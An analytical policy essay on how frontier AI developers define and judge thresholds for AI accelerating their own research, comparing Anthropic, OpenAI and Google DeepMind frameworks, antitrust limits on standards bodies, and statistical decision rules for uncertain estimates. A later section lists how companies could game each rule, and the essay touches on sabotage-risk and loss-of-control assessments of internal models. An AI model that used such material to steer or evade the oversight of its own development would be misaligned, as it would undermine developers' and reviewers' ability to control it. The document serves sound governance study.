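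Two US Supreme Court decisions show how disputes in standards bodies can go wrong. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people connected with a manufacturer of boiler safety devices used their positions in the society to produce a letter that made a competitor's device look unsafe. The Court held the society itself liable. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipe, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that influencing a private association this way was not exempt from antitrust law.

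Both cases count against letting companies vote on complaints about their rivals. A developer that lost customers after its rivals ruled against it would have an obvious argument in court, even if the ruling was correct. Written reasons, an appeal and judges with no stake in the outcome would make a ruling easier to defend. US law also treats standards bodies more leniently than other agreements between competitors. Courts weigh the benefits of their work against the harm to competition, and a body that registers with the government in advance faces ordinary rather than triple damages.

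Agreeing on how to measure acceleration should carry little antitrust risk, but agreeing on how to respond to it is much riskier. If five developers promised one another to stop training larger models whenever their acceleration estimates reached 2, they would be agreeing to limit output, which is a classic subject of antitrust cases even when the motive is safety. Each company can set such a threshold for itself, and a government can set one for all of them. A consortium that wants its members to agree on a shared threshold would need clear permission from the authorities first.

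### Splitting up the powers

These powers don't all have to belong to one organization. Evaluators could write the method and publish it for comment, so that developers could point out what wouldn't work. They could also make the estimates, since they already have some access and are trusted because they don't sell AI. A separate panel, including statisticians and economists from outside the evaluators' own circle, could hear objections. It would need a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, because a ruling after 22 months would be useless. Only a government should demand records and impose fines, with a right to appeal to a court.

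The arrangement could start without a legal duty to comply. Companies could accept the panel by contract, much as SPEC's licensees accept its rules, and the panel could annotate disputed estimates instead of deleting them. Its only sanction would be to say publicly that a company had ignored a ruling or refused to supply evidence. That may be enough for a company that has promised its customers and employees to take safety seriously. Only a legal duty would work for a company that has made no such promise or has stopped caring about it, and no existing body clearly has the power to impose one for estimates of acceleration.

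## Using an uncertain estimate in a risk threshold

For now, each AI company writes its own acceleration threshold and decides for itself whether its AI has crossed that threshold. How much an error in the estimate matters depends on how the threshold is worded, the rule for acting on uncertain evidence, and what the company has to do once the threshold is crossed.

### What the three companies measure

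Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and that research automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff, more chips and general gains in productivity don't count as automation.

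Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is worth 9 times as much computation. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. A year that brought 18 times as much would be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal (ln 18 / ln 9).

The policy uses two baselines for the rate of progress without significant AI contributions to research. One is the rate Anthropic would expect, and the other is the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. Progress must be twice as fast as both, so the threshold is twice the higher baseline. If the fastest past rate was 10 index points a year, but today's larger staff and chip supply would produce 12 points a year without AI, the threshold is 24 points a year.

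The baselines at least stay fixed from one estimate to the next. If a company instead compared each year with the year before, a lasting doubling of its pace would show up as an acceleration of 2 in the first year and 1 in the second, even though it was still progressing twice as fast as it did before the doubling.

Anthropic has changed the wording of its threshold, however. In February the threshold referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this meant progress in capabilities, because readers could have taken the phrase to mean doubling researchers' productivity. By July the definition no longer included the dates. The same evidence could meet the threshold under one baseline but not the other, so a company that rewrites its threshold should publish its estimate under both wordings.

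OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reached High for self-improvement if it helped every researcher, relative to 2024, as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would have. It could reach Critical if, for several months, it produced new generations of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. OpenAI called this a lagging indicator. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before anyone could confirm that the model had crossed the threshold.

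The leading indicator for the Critical threshold was a superhuman research-scientist agent. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing such an agent from current models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework based one risk level on whether AI had made progress substantially faster than historical rates, but gave no number. A higher level applied to models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

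| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration that counts | 2 times | 5 times, for Critical | "Substantial" |
| Baseline | Expected rate and fastest sustained rate, both without significant AI help | 2024 | Historical rates |
| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company |
| What follows | Security, monitoring and alignment work, and reports with outside review | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Stronger security and a safety review |

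A twofold acceleration would meet Anthropic's numerical condition but fall far short of OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical. Whether it met Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on the meaning of "substantial". So one company could announce that it had crossed its threshold while another didn't, even if AI had accelerated their research by the same amount.

### What a crossing changes

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to finish ambitious security research projects, log and analyze all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and test its safeguards more rigorously. It also plans to publish risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". It had already launched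 the security projects by April.

An earlier version of the policy would have restricted Anthropic far more if a model crossed a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped a pledge to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Under the current policy, Anthropic would still delay development if it had, or would soon have, a model past the research threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

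The law adds little on this risk. OpenAI (2026) says its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the legal requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But it defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so faster research alone doesn't qualify. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

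Acceleration can matter to these assessments because it can cause other risks, especially loss of control, but neither law appears to require a company to report an estimate of acceleration itself. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles SB 53's definitions in separate documents.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of July 15, a week after the current threshold took effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's review later revealed that Anthropic made this claim less confidently in the private version of the report.

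The report also covered "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that two measures gave different impressions of it. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could replace the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. If so, a general index could miss some of the improvement that matters most for research.

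Published estimates then rose through the autumn. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 from a Haiku model's system card, and 1.9 from METR, whose estimate included more unreleased models. Changes in data and method may explain some of the rise.

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's review of the August report, published on November 5, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. METR disagreed about the early warning but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

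A day later, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, went further and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed, because METR had found that progress was about twice as fast and had attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI.

Anthropic's next two statements look contradictory. In the November 9 system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones.

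Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, but it sets no deadline for the doubling. On a literal reading, a company that expected its pace to double in ten years would already have met the threshold. A company that waited for near-certainty, however, could put off the decision until the doubling was visible. A better wording would be "we think it more likely than not that the pace will double within six months". Forecasters could then score the company's judgment after six months.

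Whether a model or the company's pace meets the research threshold also affects when outside review is required. The policy requires it when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold but no existing model has, that rule may not apply yet. The policy does list outside review among its planned measures, and METR has already been reviewing the company's reports. It would still be better to tie the requirement to the company's determination that it has met the threshold, because acceleration comes from everything a company uses and not from one model.

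Mowshowitz expects companies to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model crossed one on a technicality and seemed harmless, he thinks the company would change the wording or ignore the crossing. If a model fell just short but was clearly dangerous in the intended way, he expects the company to act. Anthropic's November decision is some evidence for the second prediction, since the company acted on a forecast when the published central estimate was below 2. Mowshowitz thinks companies should honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because they are most tempted to find excuses when in a hurry to release something.

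### How likely was a doubling?

METR's main estimate from the capability index was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. To see how firmly such an estimate answers a yes-or-no question, suppose that the logarithm of the true acceleration follows a normal curve. Call the median *m* and the standard deviation of the logarithm *s*. The chance that the true acceleration *A* is above 2 is then

P(A > 2) = 1 − Φ(ln(2/m) / s)

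where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. The width of the interval gives *s* = ln(2.8/1.5) / 3.92, or about 0.159. With *m* at 1.9, the chance is about 37%.

| Assumption | Median | Chance that the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is right on average | 1.90 | 37% |
| Errors inflated the estimate by 10% | 1.73 | 18% |
| The true median is 10% higher | 2.09 | 61% |

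An error of 10% in either direction is plausible, since a few old models tested with poor software would be enough to cause it. Such an error would change the answer from "probably not" to either "very probably not" or "probably".

The choice of curve matters as much. METR's interval isn't symmetric around 1.9 on a logarithmic scale, so a log-normal curve with a median of 1.9 and the same width has an interval of 1.4 to 2.6. A log-normal curve that matches both ends of METR's interval has a median of 2.05 and gives a 56% chance of a doubling.

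Widening the interval has less effect. If the 95% interval were as wide as METR's informal range of 1.3 to 3, the chance would rise only from 37% to 41%. With a median this close to 2, finding out whether the estimate is biased is more useful than estimating the interval's width.

These percentages show only how sensitive the answer is. They are not the probability that Anthropic crossed its threshold, because they leave out the redacted evidence and are calculated as if a statistical confidence interval described everything METR knew.

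### All acceleration, or only AI's part?

The calculation also assumes that the threshold counts all acceleration relative to the earlier period, whatever its cause. Anthropic's wording mostly supports this, because the whole doubling counts as long as AI could plausibly have caused a substantial part of it. For example, if the pace rose to 2.1 times its old level and AI caused 60% of the increase, the company would meet the threshold, although AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times its old level.

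But the first of the two baselines, "the rate we'd expect", could mean the rate that Anthropic's present staff and chips would produce without AI. Gains from hiring and computing power would then raise the baseline and stop counting towards the doubling. If AI's share of the increase is kept at METR's guess of 80%, the same curve gives very different results for three versions of the threshold.

| What has to reach 2 | Acceleration over the earlier period this requires | Chance |
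|---|---|---|
| Present pace / earlier pace | 2.00 | 37% |
| Pace due to AI / earlier pace | 2.25 | 14% |
| Present pace / pace now without the extra AI help | 2.67 | 2% |

The last row overstates the difficulty, because researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025, and removing that help too would lower the baseline. Even so, the choice of quantity changes the answer more than the 10% errors did. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga summarized it, used research without AI as the baseline, while METR's 1.9 is relative to the past. Different baselines could therefore explain part of the apparent disagreement between August and November. A threshold should specify one formula and its input data, so that different people with the same records get the same number.

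### Four decision rules

The company could act on its central estimate, responding when its best guess reaches 2 and doing nothing at 1.9. This rule is easy to understand, but it treats overestimates and underestimates equally, which makes sense only if they do equal harm. It also treats an estimate of 1.9 that could be off by 5% the same as one that could be off by half.

A company can *act on the upper bound*, responding when the top of its 95% interval reaches 2, a doubling. METR's upper bound is 2.8, so the company would act. With the log-normal curve above, the rule would have applied once the median passed 1.46. If better data halved the spread, the rule wouldn't apply until the median passed 1.71. Companies that want to avoid unnecessary safeguards therefore have a reason to measure more precisely.

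A company might require several indicators to agree, such as a capability index, a timed experiment with researchers and a staff survey. Suppose each has a 60% chance of detecting a real doubling and a 20% chance of indicating one that hasn't happened, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of detecting a real doubling | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 94% | 49% |
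| At least two | 65% | 10% |
| All three | 22% | 1% |

Requiring all three indicators to agree would miss most real crossings. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise, but less so if the indicators share errors. For example, if all three measure only tasks with checkable answers, the second and third add little.

It can also be difficult to decide whether an indicator counts as evidence that a threshold has been crossed. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, according to Brinsa. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. To decide whether 12 is enough, someone has to work out how much uplift is needed to double progress.

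Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress takes an uplift of about 10. She reasons that if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. By the square-root formula for labour and compute, that requires an uplift of 4 to 9, and more after several months of fast progress have used up the easy improvements. The poll supports a doubling under both this estimate and Redwood Research's figure of 5.3. But if Anthropic's own April conversion implies that a doubling takes an uplift of about 40, the same poll counts against one. The company would therefore have to choose the conversion before it saw the poll.

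A threshold rule can put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the threshold counts as crossed unless the company can show that it isn't. OpenAI has used this rule for hacking ability. After GPT-5.6 Sol and other models had reached only the High level, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities, and treated that as a reason to tell the public at once. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026. It had decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold it used at the time, but found it increasingly hard to rule out a crossing with confidence. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risks instead of relying only on that judgment.

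This rule is numerically similar to the upper-bound rule. To show that the chance of a doubling was below 5%, the company would need a median estimate under about 1.54. The rules differ when there is no estimate. A company could avoid the upper-bound rule by not measuring, because there would then be no upper bound. Under a burden of proof, the lack of an estimate would count as crossing the threshold.

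METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows how the burden of proof can cause a false alarm. On the company's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on automated research. A strict reviewer with only that evidence would have required safeguards against a risk that METR, which had other evidence, judged very low. But Anthropic could have prevented this with a better survey, and the burden of proof is partly meant to give it a reason to run one.

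### Weighing false alarms against missed crossings

The best point at which to act depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed crossing costs *M*, acting makes sense when the probability *p* of a crossing satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should act when the probability of a crossing is above 50%. If a missed crossing is three times as bad as the other mistake, it should act above 25%. It should then act at 37% but not at 18%, so the 10% error from the earlier example would reverse the decision. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad, the company should act above 10%, and therefore at all three probabilities in that example.

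So the amount of evidence a company needs should depend partly on what it must do after crossing the threshold. Logging its AI development more thoroughly and inviting an outside review are fairly cheap, and both remain useful if the acceleration turns out to be 1.7. Stopping a large training run is expensive and may let a less careful competitor take the lead, which was Anthropic's reason for giving up unconditional commitments. A 37% chance of a doubling easily justifies better logging and an outside review. Whether it justifies stopping a training run depends on how much harm the delay would prevent, which the acceleration estimate doesn't measure.

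Many false alarms would also just be early. Suppose acceleration rises by 0.1 a month. A rule that applies at 1.46 would then take effect a little over five months before one that applies at 2, and the company would soon have needed the safeguards anyway. But if the faster pace came from a one-time change and levelled off below 2, the company would be burdened indefinitely by safeguards it didn't need. It therefore needs a way to remove them when later evidence shows that the alarm was false.

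Removing safeguards should take stronger evidence than keeping them. If the threshold were 2 and successive estimates were 2.05, 1.95 and 2.1, a company that followed the central estimate would introduce safeguards, drop them and introduce them again within months, although nothing had clearly changed. It could avoid this by keeping the safeguards until the upper bound of its estimate fell below 2.

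### Which rule is hardest to game?

A company may want to stay below its threshold or, if it is trying to impress investors, to announce that it has crossed.

| Rule | Easiest way to avoid a crossing | Easiest way to announce one early |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | Choose an analysis with a low result | Choose an analysis with a high result |
| Upper bound | Leave sources of error out of the interval | Measure carelessly, so that the interval is wide |
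| Several indicators | Add an indicator that rarely reacts | Use indicators that repeat the same evidence |
| Burden of proof | Find a lenient reviewer | Offer no evidence |

The central estimate is the easiest to manipulate, either up or down, because METR's reasonable analyses alone produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Fixing the analysis in advance would help, but a company could still choose which models to include and how to test them.

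A burden of proof is the hardest rule for a company to game by making its estimate look low, provided that someone outside the company judges the evidence. This is because hiding data or skipping a test weakens the company's case. The rule loses much of its value if the company judges its own evidence. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator, while OpenAI had brought in several for biology and hacking.

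A company that wanted to exaggerate its acceleration would find it hardest to game a rule that requires the indicators to agree, if those indicators are independent. It could easily get a flattering staff survey, but it would also need a timed experiment or an outside evaluator's test to show similar acceleration.

Since no single rule resists both kinds of gaming, a policy could introduce safeguards in two steps. Less demanding safeguards, such as closer monitoring and an outside review, would begin when the developer can't show that a doubling is unlikely. More demanding ones would begin when at least two of three independent indicators show a doubling. Anthropic's policy allows for this, since it suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

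METR's estimate of 1.9 would have triggered the first step for Anthropic by early November at the latest, without anyone having to settle whether the true figure was above 2. The step would probably have applied to the July models too, because Anthropic could hardly have shown that a doubling was unlikely. By Brinsa's account, the private version of the August report called an acceleration above 2 plausible, and METR's review reached a similar view of the threshold.
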